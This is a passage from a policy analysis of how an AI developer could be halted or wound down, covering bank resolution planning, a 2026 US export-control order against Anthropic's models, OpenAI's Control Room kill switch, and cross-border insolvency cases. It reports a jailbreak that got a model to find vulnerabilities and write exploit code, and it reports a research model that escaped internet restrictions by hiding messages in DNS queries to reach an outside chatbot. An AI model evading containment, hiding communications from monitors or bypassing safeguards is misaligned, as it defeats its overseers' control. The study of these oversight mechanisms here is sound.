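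When a bank enters resolution, its trading partners may have the right to end their financial contracts with it. The FSB's standard lets authorities suspend that right for a strictly limited time, such as two business days, which may be long enough to move the contracts to another bank. Moving a large AI service to another supplier's chips could take weeks, so a developer would need protection for much longer, and its suppliers would expect payment throughout.

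### Credit Suisse and the case against planning

When the Swiss government arranged Credit Suisse's sale to UBS in March 2023, it set aside a plan that would have turned the parent's loss-absorbing debt into shares and kept the bank open. Instead, the authorities wrote off $17 billion of the bank's riskiest bonds, backed up to 100 billion Swiss francs of emergency lending with a state guarantee, and promised to cover some of UBS's losses. In the FSB's terms, the finance minister thought the plan feasible but not credible. In a statement quoted by Gould, the minister said that following it would have been legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage.

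Some of the preparation was still useful, since bondholders took losses that would otherwise have fallen on someone else. The main problem was that the government had only one elaborate plan and didn't want to use it. Switzerland has since proposed stricter capital rules, better access to central bank lending, and a wider range of resolution options. An AI regulator could likewise prepare separate plans for selling the developer, closing it, and keeping only its critical services running. Ministers in a hurry would probably look for a buyer, as Switzerland did with UBS, and the most likely candidates would be a rival developer or a cloud company that already holds the model weights.

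Gould draws a more sceptical conclusion from Credit Suisse and from Silicon Valley Bank, which failed the same month. The FDIC opened a temporary bank for Silicon Valley Bank's insured deposits on a Friday, and by Sunday the government had decided to protect all its depositors. Gould doubts that anyone had planned for that. In Gould's experience, living wills are long compliance documents that nobody could use in a crisis, and regulators have used them to impose capital and liquidity requirements without proper rule-making. Gould would have the largest groups submit living wills only every five to ten years.

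In May 2026, Gould abstained from the FDIC's vote on feedback letters to the eight largest groups, although the letters identified no new shortcomings. Gould (2026) argued in a statement that it is pointless to try to remove the risk that a failure won't follow the plan, because the failure "almost certainly" will not. A month later he voted for an FDIC proposal to cut back the separate plans for the deposit-taking banks inside such groups. In *Full Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould* (2026), he urged the agency to build its own ability to handle failures instead.

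Nobody appears to have answered Gould point by point, but other authorities have defended planning. The consultancy Patomak Global Partners, in *Resolution Planning Faces Regulatory Uncertainty*, contrasts Gould's position with the FSB's continued support. The FSB argues that recent failures exposed gaps in carrying out resolution more than gaps in policy, and it wants more testing. The FSB's report found authorities broadly satisfied with progress at 29 global banks but still concerned about funding and cross-border bail-ins, though the assessments came from the banks' home authorities. Smith's letter makes an economic case for planning. Britain's Financial Policy Committee believes that credible resolution arrangements make crises less likely and failures less costly, and partly for that reason it lowered its benchmark for how much capital the banking system needs.

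British regulators have also accepted part of the complaint about paperwork. In March they reduced reporting and disclosure requirements while keeping the framework, according to Credit Connect's *Bank of England streamlines reporting and disclosure requirements* (2026).

Gould cites an FDIC inspector general's finding that the agency was not ready to handle large regional failures, but this evidence supports better planning as much as less planning. As his footnote explains, the same report also recommended improving the banks' plans, partly because the agency had paused them from 2018 to 2021 and had too few staff to review them.

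Gould's objections also apply less to AI developers than to banks. He thinks it odd for a deposit-taking bank to tell the FDIC how to do its job, but reasonable for a parent company to plan its own bankruptcy, because its managers would have to file for it. The managers of an American AI developer would also have to file for its bankruptcy. Gould also doubts the value of another plan from a bank that has been submitting them since 2012. No AI developer appears to have submitted one, so a first attempt could reveal basic problems such as missing copies of the weights or a subsidiary with no cash.

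Gould's warning about paperwork does apply to AI developers. A developer could write hundreds of pages about its governance and still not know how to lock a backup in another country. A short plan with regular drills would be more useful, though he is also sceptical of more capability testing. His interval of five to ten years would be far too long for an AI developer, which may replace its main model several times a year. A supervisor could check the inventory of weights and the cash forecast every quarter, and ask for the rest of the plan again only when the group's structure or main contracts change.

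## Ordering a developer to stop

Even a well-rehearsed plan may have to start without warning. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to cut foreign nationals off from its two newest models, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. The case covered only two models and lasted 18 days, but it is the best evidence so far of how one government's order affects a worldwide service.

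### From the order to the release

Anthropic had released both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

The letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone,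 including Americans. It also asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reported. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 kept running.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and allowed foreign staff at those organisations and at Anthropic to use it, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide from 1 July, first in Anthropic's own products and later through the cloud companies.

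### Two accounts of the danger

Both sides trace the order to a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used one to make Fable 5 find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

David Sacks, who had by then left the White House, gave the government's side. He said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused (quoted in Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau,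 later told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House first, according to S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. It later tested other models on the same tasks and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter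 asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

If Anthropic's tests are right, foreign spies could get most of what the order denied them from other sources. But the tests are Anthropic's own, and Commerce has not published its evaluation. Officials could also reasonably fear that one bypass would lead to others, because Fable 5 had all of Mythos 5's abilities underneath its safeguards. Politics makes the government's motives harder to judge. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to allow some military uses of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

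The two sides also differ on what happened before the letter. Sacks described a refusal, and Politico reported that officials had asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic mentioned no such request in its statement. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick when officials had first raised their concerns and whether the company had a chance to fix the problem (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

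To get the models back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick's release letter said the company had committed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if "circumstances change". Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing it and gives no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reported that by September Lutnick was saying "We trust Anthropic", but the availability of the company's models still depends on that trust.

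### How export control law reached a chatbot

Congress designed export controls mainly for goods and technical information that leave the country. Commerce applied them to a running AI service in four steps:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce require licences for exports of civilian technology that has military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed regulations.
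2. The "deemed export" rule extends this to foreign nationals inside the United States, such as an engineer on a work visa.
3. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.
4. Lutnick's letter relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries and on a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second power before.

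The fourth step is weak because the regulation concerns a short list of countries, while Lutnick's letter covered foreigners from every country. The House members also asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that the Act requires for emerging technology. Kessler answered in July that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the same review by other departments as licence applications.

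The larger dispute is over whether using a model remotely is an export. A user sends text and gets text back, without receiving the weights or the source code. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked it.

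Commerce could reply that access gives away some of the technology. A rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this would persuade a court. The deemed export rule doesn't apply to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain what someone needs to build or use a controlled cyber tool. That would justify blocking those answers, but to justify cutting off every foreign user, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the answers.

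The case for controlling weights is much stronger, because the weights are the technology itself. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, assumes that the weights of American models stay in the United States while only access crosses borders. That is doubtful for the copies Amazon keeps in its regional data centres. Sending a copy to a data centre abroad looks like an ordinary export. This matters more for a wind-down than the argument about chatbots, because if a similar letter covered Example Group's weights, the group could need a licence to move a backup from Singapore to Ireland.

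Legion, an American legal technology company that used Fable 5, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled. Commerce lifted the order a week later, and no court appears to have ruled on whether access is an export.

### Users outside the United States

Published evidence of harm to users abroad is limited. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Legion complained that its teams in Canada losing access had significantly damaged its business. Axios reported that the shutdown had weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. The first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were all American, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign Glasswing partners. Nobody appears to have published how many users abroad were affected or an example of one who was seriously harmed.

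This is weak evidence that a shutdown does little harm. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and those who did could go back to Opus 4.8. In a wind-down, the developer would withdraw models that people had used for months, possibly leaving them with no older model to return to.

The order showed how hard it is to separate users by nationality. A developer can block most users in a particular country by their network addresses and billing details, but neither shows that a customer in Ohio is French. Many requests also come from other companies' software. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, advised customers to look for internal tools and automated agents that might be calling the models without anyone having chosen those models. A list of approved organisations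 worked on 26 June. It exempted all their employees, including foreign ones, so nobody had to check passports. A wind-down order could use the same method to keep named hospitals connected. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect users' nationality, which might make a narrower order feasible next time.

The ban on foreign employees could have been more damaging. Rozenshtein warned that it might shut out some of the researchers who could fix the problem. The exemption for Anthropic's foreign staff came after two weeks and covered only Mythos 5, although Fable 5 is the same model underneath. Anthropic still built its new classifier but hasn't disclosed whether the ban slowed the work. Example Group employs its researchers in Britain, so a similar order could leave it unable to repair or safely close its model.

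Customers got no notice. According to Spencer Fane, their contracts didn't help much because an 18-day suspension is too long for the credits that usually cover brief outages but may be too short to justify ending a contract. The firm suggests that customers ask for contract terms requiring warning of pending government action and help moving to another model.

Host authorities could do little once the order had gone out. European leaders met President Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at a G7 summit in France the following week, but the meeting was inconclusive, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. The European Commission can take a model off its market but has no power to keep one there. A host country could seize a server holding a copy of the weights, but it would also need the encryption keys and engineers to run the model.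 An American cloud company that helped would risk penalties in the United States.

A host can do more beforehand. It could require hospitals and other critical users to have a second supplier ready, and negotiate with the United States for advance warning or exemptions. RUSI describes European and British plans for home-grown models but doubts that full independence is possible. Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. A lawsuit might eventually restore a service, but a court would be unlikely to act within 90 minutes.

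### OpenAI stops itself

In September 2026 a research model at OpenAI found a gap in the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet during training. It contacted an outside chatbot by hiding messages in DNS queries, the requests computers make to look up web addresses, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The monitoring system raised an alert, which a human reviewer acknowledged, but the run did not stop automatically. Staff were unsure whether it should have stopped, and shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

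OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". When training restarted, the models had no live internet access. The pause covered research, so customers kept their service.

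In November OpenAI announced a system called Control Room, which can stop any job on its research computers. Each job has an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the number is still authorised. If a monitor or a person cancels the number, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the software stores recent authorisations for a short time to cope with the volume of requests. The check does not rely on the researchers' own code, which makes the system harder for a misbehaving agent to get around. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that Control Room does not cover the models that serve customers, which OpenAI has separate ways of taking offline.

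A company can halt its own work much more precisely than a government can. It knows which jobs are dangerous and can leave the others running, and it can stop a job on its own systems in another country without asking a court there. But it decides when the danger is over, and it has a commercial reason to decide quickly. It also can't stop a rival, or a former partner with its own copy of the weights. A government order binds a company that doesn't want to stop, and the threat of criminal penalties discourages staff from quietly carrying on. But the government still needs the company to carry out the order. Anthropic's models went offline within hours because Anthropic had a way to switch them off and chose to obey.

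A supervisor could therefore require every frontier developer to build a system like Control Room for all its models, including those at cloud companies, and to test it regularly. Control Room blocks all requests if it fails, which is sensible for experiments but could cut off a hospital that relies on a model. In an insolvency, a liquidator could accidentally cause this by dismissing the people who maintain the system. So critical services would need a separate control with its own staff and budget.

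### Choices for whoever drafts the order

The June order had defects that a drafter could avoid:

| Choice | What Commerce did in June | A better option for a wind-down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Restricted two models for every foreign national | Name the models and the activities to stop, such as training, public access or copying weights; sort users by organisation or location |
| Notice | Gave the company about 90 minutes and its customers nothing | Lock the weights immediately, then give customers time to move |
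| Critical services | Exempted nobody for two weeks | Attach a list of users who keep access, with a date for each to switch |
| Repair staff | Barred foreign employees for two weeks | Exempt named engineers from the start and log what they do |
| Appeal | Offered none in the letter, so a challenger had to sue | Let a judge review the evidence within days, in secret if necessary, while the order stays in force |
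| End date | Made the order last "until further notice" | Let the order lapse unless the authority renews it, and state what the company must do to have it lifted |

Some of these options depend on earlier preparation. An official with an hour to draft an order can't find out which hospitals use a model or which engineers hold the keys, so those lists would have to come from the developer's wind-down plan. Exemptions also add risk, because each exempt hospital or engineer is another possible route to the model. If insiders may be stealing the weights, the authority might have to bar even the repair staff until it has checked them.

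An end date suits the ban on using a model but not the duty to guard it. If the whole order lapsed after 30 days, the company could stop paying for security on the day it regained the right to sell. A drafter could put the ban and the duty in separate clauses so that the duty lasts longer.

The length of the ban also matters because a halted developer still has bills. Suppose an order stops Example Group from serving any customers, but the group keeps its whole staff in the hope of reopening. It would still pay $750 million a month for staff, security and computing it can't cancel. The parent's $1.0 billion of unpledged cash would last about 40 days. If Ireland and Singapore let the subsidiaries there lend the parent the other $1.5 billion, the money would last about 100 days. An order "until further notice" could therefore bankrupt the group before anyone had decided whether its model was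 safe.

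## Insolvency proceedings in several countries

If an order bankrupted Example Group, its parent in Delaware and its subsidiaries in Ireland, the UK and Singapore could end up in four separate proceedings, with different people in control of each. Insolvency law treats each company in a group separately, and no court can take charge of all of them in every country.

### Filing in the United States

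The parent's board would probably file under Chapter 11, the part of American bankruptcy law for companies that want to keep operating while they deal with their debts. According to the U.S. Courts' public guide *Chapter 11*, a company can file where it has its domicile or principal place of business, so the parent could file in Delaware. Creditors who meet certain conditions can also file a petition against a company that won't file.

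The filing starts an automatic stay, which halts lawsuits, debt collection and repossession over debts from before that day. Suppliers generally can't cancel a contract just because the customer has filed, though they can insist on payment for what they deliver afterwards. Under American law the stay applies worldwide, but in practice it restrains only creditors with assets or business in the United States, so a large cloud company would obey it, while the local owner of Example Group's training site in the Emirates might not.

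The parent's managers would normally stay in charge. Courts rarely replace managers with an outside trustee, and do so for reasons such as fraud or gross mismanagement. The US trustee, a Justice Department official with a separate role, monitors the company's reports and appoints a committee of creditors, usually the holders of the seven largest unsecured claims. For an AI developer, most of the committee's seats would probably go to cloud and chip companies, and the US trustee would have to decide whether a conflict of interest disqualified any that hoped to buy the business.

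The company must also file lists of its assets and contracts, which are normally public. Judges can seal trade secrets, and the parent should request sealing before it lists the location of every copy of its weights.

Lenders strongly influence how long the case lasts. The parent can't spend the $3.5 billion it has pledged as collateral without the lenders' consent or a court order that protects them. New lenders would want to be repaid before existing ones, and new lenders commonly set deadlines, such as a sale of the business within 60 or 90 days.

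The parent's stay does not protect its subsidiaries. They could file in Delaware too, because a foreign company needs only some property in the United States to qualify, and a modest bank deposit can be enough. But the UK subsidiary's directors might not wait for a Delaware filing, because British law can make them personally liable if they let the company keep trading when they should have known that insolvency was unavoidable. The subsidiary has no cash, so they would probably ask for administration within days of the parent's payments stopping. An outside administrator would then run the company.

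### How a foreign court recognises the proceeding

Whoever runs an insolvent company usually needs recognition from a court in another country before dealing with the company's property there. In 1997, the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) wrote a model law for this that countries can copy into their own legislation. Its aims include cooperation between courts and greater legal certainty for trade (UNCITRAL, 1997). It doesn't merge proceedings from different countries or settle which creditors are paid first.

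Chapter 15 is the American version. Suppose an Irish court appoints a liquidator for Example Group's Irish subsidiary, which has some money in a New York bank. Under Chapter 15, as printed in the U.S. Code (2014), the liquidator would go through these steps:

1. The liquidator files a petition with a certified copy of the Irish court's decision and a list of any other foreign proceedings about the company.
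2. While the petition is pending, the liquidator can ask for urgent protection, such as a halt to seizures of the company's property.
3. The American judge decides whether the Irish proceeding is "main" or "nonmain". It is main if Ireland is the company's centre of main interests, and nonmain if the company only has an establishment there, meaning a place of lasting business activity. If it has neither, the judge can't recognise the proceeding.
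4. Recognition as main brings an automatic stay over the company's American property and lets the liquidator run its business there. In a nonmain proceeding, the liquidator gets only the help the judge chooses to give.

The judge can also order people to give evidence. An Irish liquidator could use such an order to question the parent's engineers about which copies of the weights serve Irish customers.

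UNCITRAL lists 62 states that have used the Model Law in reforming their own law, though some changed it a good deal. Several countries that matter to AI developers are missing:

| Place | 1997 Model Law | Treatment of a foreign proceeding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Adopted in 2005 | Recognition under Chapter 15 |
| Great Britain | Adopted in 2006 | Recognition by a court, whether or not the other country would return the favour |
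| Singapore | Adopted in 2017 | Recognition by a court, with more room to refuse on public-policy grounds |
| Ireland, France, Germany, the Netherlands | Not adopted | Automatic recognition within the EU; national law for everyone else |
| United Arab Emirates | Adopted only in two financial free zones | Uncertain in the rest of the country |
| Cayman Islands | Not adopted | Help from the courts under local statute and case law |
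| China | Not adopted | Recognition only with a treaty or reciprocity |

The EU as a body has not adopted the Model Law (Adler, 2014), but its own rules also depend on a company's centre of main interests. Under the 2015 EU Insolvency Regulation, a main proceeding in one member state takes effect automatically in all the others except Denmark. Another member state where the company has an establishment can open a secondary proceeding, limited to the assets there. The regulation covers only companies whose centre is in the EU. A Delaware order about Example Group's parent would therefore have no automatic effect in Ireland, and Irish judges would have to decide under older case law whether to help. Automatic recognition between Britain and EU member states ended when Britain left the EU.

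In July 2026, the United Arab Emirates still had no comprehensive framework for cross-border insolvency outside two financial free zones, according to the advisory firm Rödl & Partner (2026). These zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre and the Abu Dhabi Global Market, have their own courts. Chambers' *Insolvency 2025* (2025) notes that the federal bankruptcy law doesn't adopt the UNCITRAL Model Law. A liquidator might first get recognition from the Dubai free-zone court and then take that court's order to the ordinary courts, but Chambers describes this route as untested.

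In 2026 the Emirates introduced a temporary insolvency regime for debtors whose business had suffered in the Iran war, according to Latham & Watkins' *UAE Implements the Provisions of Chapter V of the UAE Bankruptcy Law* (2026). If the owner of Example Group's training site used this regime, two insolvent companies could be in dispute over the same building.

China's current bankruptcy law has a single article on cross-border cases. Zhang (2021) found in *Globalized Cross-Border Insolvency Law* that foreign representatives had considerable difficulty meeting its conditions. Chen (2025), who took part in drafting a new law, reports in *A Milestone in the Evolution of China's Bankruptcy Law* that the first draft would replace the article with a five-article chapter. The draft still requires reciprocity, and it would require certain Chinese claims to be paid before any money went to foreign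 creditors. It would also allow the court where a group's controlling company is based to pool the assets of companies too entangled to separate.

Chinese lawmakers began reviewing a second draft revision of the enterprise bankruptcy law on 25 August 2026. The draft clarifies the effect of Chinese proceedings abroad, according to Xinhua's *China mulls 2nd draft revision on enterprise bankruptcy law* (2026). Lawmakers do not appear to have passed it yet, and UNCITRAL's (2026) status table of 1 September does not list China as having adopted the Model Law.

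### Where a company has its centre

A company's centre of main interests is the place where it is regularly run, as far as outsiders can tell. Courts presume that this is the country of its registered office unless evidence shows otherwise. Sunac, a Chinese property developer, has a parent company in the Cayman Islands, but an American court recognised its Hong Kong proceeding as the main one because Hong Kong had always been the primary place of its business and decisions, according to a summary from the American Bankruptcy Institute. A Chinese AI developer with a Cayman parent might get similar treatment.

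Example Group's Irish subsidiary takes instructions from the American parent on prices and products, but its centre would probably still be in Ireland, because its customers sign contracts with the Dublin office and pay into an Irish account. In 2006, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar company, Eurofood, a Dublin subsidiary of the Italian food group Parmalat. Courts in Italy and Ireland had both claimed jurisdiction over its insolvency. The Court of Justice held that a parent's control over decisions is not enough to move a subsidiary's centre out of the country of its registered office if the subsidiary does business there.

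The result could be different for the Singapore subsidiary if its directors live in California and its customers deal with a sales team there. In 2019 Singapore's High Court found that Zetta Jet, a private jet company registered in Singapore, had its centre in the United States because it was run from there. The court recognised an American bankruptcy trustee as the person in charge.

On facts like these, a Delaware court would lead the Singapore subsidiary's case and an Irish court would lead the Irish subsidiary's. This would affect whether the parent could borrow the $1.5 billion that the two subsidiaries hold. The Delaware judge might let the Singapore company lend the parent its $0.6 billion to keep the model running, in return for priority when the parent repays its debts. An Irish liquidator would have little reason to lend the Irish company's $0.9 billion to an insolvent American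 company.

The location of the weights would hardly count in either case, because customers and lenders can't see it.

### The model law on groups

The 1997 Model Law deals with one company at a time. The law firm Baker McKenzie says the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers exposed this as a major gap. UNCITRAL adopted a separate model law for groups of companies in 2019 and published it with a guide for lawmakers (UNCITRAL, 2020).

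Under the model law on groups, companies from several countries can join a "planning proceeding" in one court, where a representative of the group works out a joint solution. Each company remains separate. Skadden's *Update on UNCITRAL* (2019) explains that the court can reduce the need for local proceedings by promising foreign creditors the treatment they would have had at home. Example Group's Irish customers could keep their place in the Irish order of payment while a Delaware court organised a single sale.

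No country appears to have enacted this law. The UK intends to, according to the UK Government's *Implementation of two UNCITRAL Model Laws on Insolvency*. Singapore's law ministry has accepted a recommendation to adopt it in full, according to IWIRC's *7 July 2026 Article on Model Law Adoption* (2026). Singapore Management University's *UK to Adopt UNCITRAL Model Law on Enterprise Group Insolvency* (2024) notes that the law will have limited practical effect until several countries have it. Adoption by the UK and Singapore would not help Example Group much unless the United States adopted it too.

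### Safety orders despite the stay

The American stay stops creditors but not regulators enforcing safety law. The U.S. Code exempts a government's use of its "police and regulatory power", including enforcement of court judgments other than those for money. According to a legislative note printed with the Code, Congress meant the exception to protect public health and safety, not a government's financial interest in the company's property.

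A regulator can act quickly after a company files for bankruptcy. Black Diamond Energy, which had 13 oil wells in Wyoming, filed for Chapter 11 in July 2022. The state regulator sealed the wells within hours of the filing because the company had ignored earlier orders, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024). The company broke several seals and restarted production. The regulator then sealed the wells again and found two oil spills.

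Kotler and Heaton (2026) report in *Efforts to Collect a Prepetition Debt Are Not the End of the* that a federal district court upheld the regulator's actions in 2025. The judge asked whether the regulator was mainly protecting the public or its own finances, and whether it was carrying out public policy or settling a private dispute. The court upheld even the demands for a $25,000 bond and a $5,000 fine, because they were meant to make the company follow the rules in future. According to ABI's *Black Diamond Energy of Del., Inc., In re*, the bankruptcy court had found that the stay did cover the fine, which it treated as a penalty for past wrongs.

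A regulator with the power to lock a developer's weights could lock them on the day of the filing. But the exception only preserves powers that regulators already have. California and New York could keep enforcing their reporting requirements, which would not let them lock or erase anything.

Foreign regulators can probably use the exception too, because the Bankruptcy Code counts foreign states as governmental units. The exception also explicitly covers organisations that act under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If governments agreed on international inspections of AI developers, Congress could add those inspectors in the same way. Under a matching rule in Chapter 15, a judge helping a foreign liquidator cannot block a regulator's safety order.

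An American bankruptcy trustee also can't always abandon a dangerous asset. In 1986 the Supreme Court considered the case of a bankrupt waste oil company whose trustee had abandoned a contaminated site in New York and withdrawn the guards. The court ruled five to four that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a law that protects the public from identified hazards. The same reasoning could stop a trustee from leaving an old backup of the weights unguarded, but only if a law required the trustee to guard it.

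### When a court refuses to help

A court can turn down a foreign request that is "manifestly" contrary to its own country's public policy. American judges rarely find such a conflict. In the Black Gold case, the court saw none and so granted recognition, according to ABI. Singapore left "manifestly" out of its law. In 2018 its High Court at first gave Zetta Jet's American trustee only very limited recognition, because the American case had gone ahead in breach of a Singapore court order.

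Patents are a closer parallel to AI. Qimonda, a German memory chip maker, became insolvent in 2009. Its administrator wanted to end other chipmakers' licences to its American patents, as German law allowed. An American bankruptcy judge refused to allow this in 2011, partly on public-policy grounds, because US law lets licensees keep their rights when a patent's owner goes bankrupt. An appeals court upheld the result in 2013 on the narrower ground that ending the licences would leave the licensees without enough protection.

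A business partner with a licence to a developer's model could make the same argument against a foreign liquidator. A court might also refuse to send model weights to a liquidator in a country that the court's own government considers hostile. No court appears to have faced that question, and export controls would probably stop the transfer first.

### Lehman Brothers

Lehman Brothers had $639 billion of assets when it filed for Chapter 11 on 15 September 2008. More than 75 separate proceedings followed around the world. The group had collected most of its cash in New York each night, so the administrators of its main London company started with almost no money to pay staff.

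Barclays bought Lehman Brothers' American brokerage within a week of Lehman's bankruptcy filing and took over many of the people and computer systems that the rest of the group relied on. Insolvency officials in other countries then had to negotiate for access to the records of the companies they were managing. Bryan Marsal, who ran the American estate, estimated that filing without preparation had destroyed as much as $75 billion of value.

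In 2009, administrators of Lehman Brothers companies in several countries signed a protocol on sharing information and coordinating their work. It was voluntary, and the London administrators of Lehman Brothers International (Europe) declined to join. That company eventually paid its creditors in full, though it took years.

For Example Group, a sale like the one to Barclays could give the buyer the login systems, encryption keys and engineers, while leaving the Irish liquidator with the customers who needed them. The judge could require the buyer to keep serving those customers for a few months, if someone asked for this during the week of the sale. A voluntary protocol would be a weak way to track the weights, because even one administrator who didn't join could have a copy that the others didn't know about.

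### Nortel

Nortel, a Canadian maker of telecoms equipment, filed for insolvency protection in Canada, the United States and England on the same day in January 2009. The English court opened proceedings for 19 Nortel companies from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, including French and Irish ones, because it found that their centre of main interests was in England.

Nortel's laboratories in different countries had developed its technology together. The Canadian company had legal title to the patents, and the other Nortel companies had exclusive licences for their own territories. The estates agreed to sell the assets first and settle how to divide the proceeds later. They raised about $7.3 billion, of which $4.5 billion came from a group including Apple and Microsoft that bought roughly 6,000 patents.

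In 2014 a judge in Toronto and a judge in Delaware held a joint trial, linked by video. The Canadian side claimed the patent money as the patents' legal owner. The American side wanted most of it because it had exclusive rights in the largest market, and the European side wanted a share for the research it had done. In May 2015 both judges rejected all three arguments and divided the money among the companies in proportion to their valid debts. After appeals, the parties settled in 2016, with about 57% going to the Canadian companies and 24% to the American ones. Professional fees in all the proceedings came to nearly $2 billion.

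The choice of rule would matter a great deal for weights that several subsidiaries developed together. Suppose a buyer pays $2.0 billion for Example Group's model, and the UK researchers did 30% of the work. The parent owes $8.0 billion, the Irish company $1.2 billion, and the UK and Singapore companies $0.4 billion each.

| Rule for dividing $2.0bn | Parent | Ireland | UK | Singapore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
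| The legal owner, here the parent, takes everything | $2.0bn | None | None | None |
| Each company is paid for its research | $1.4bn | None | $0.6bn | None |
| Pro rata to debts, as in Nortel | $1.6bn | $0.24bn | $0.08bn | $0.08bn |

The UK company's creditors, who include the researchers, would get nothing from the sale under the ownership rule. If the sale money were split by research, they would get their full $0.4 billion, and the remaining $0.2 billion would go to the parent as shareholder. Under the Nortel rule, which splits the money pro rata, they would recover 20% of what they are owed. The Irish creditors could recover about 95%, because the Nortel rule divides only the sale money and they would also have the Irish company's own $0.9 billion.

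Other courts don't have to follow the Nortel rulings, which concerned a research agreement that wasn't written with insolvency in mind. A developer could avoid much of this dispute with a contract that states which company owns the weights and how to divide the sale proceeds if the group fails. Subsidiaries may also hold copies of the weights, a problem that the buyers of Nortel's patents did not have, so the contract should require every subsidiary to give up its copies after a sale.

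Nortel's companies could argue for years because the money was safe in a bank account. If a government banned the sale of Example Group's weights, its companies would have nothing to divide. Each company might then deny owning the weights, since the owner would have to pay to guard them.

### FTX

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange with its headquarters in the Bahamas, failed in November 2022. A Bahamian court appointed a provisional liquidator for the main local company on 10 November. The next day more than 100 other companies in the group filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware under a new chief executive, John Ray. That night thieves took more than $400 million of cryptocurrency. On 12 November the Bahamian securities regulator had some of the remaining cryptocurrency moved to a digital wallet it controlled, saying it wanted to protect customers.

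Ray's team accused Bahamian officials of getting into the company's systems without permission, and refused to give the Bahamian liquidators free access to its data. The officials defended their actions. Both sides also claimed the right to deal with the international exchange's customers. They agreed to cooperate in January 2023, were back in court by March and settled in December. Customers could choose which proceeding to claim in and would get broadly the same treatment in either. Most eventually recovered more than their accounts were worth on the day of the filing, though cryptocurrency prices had risen a lot by then.

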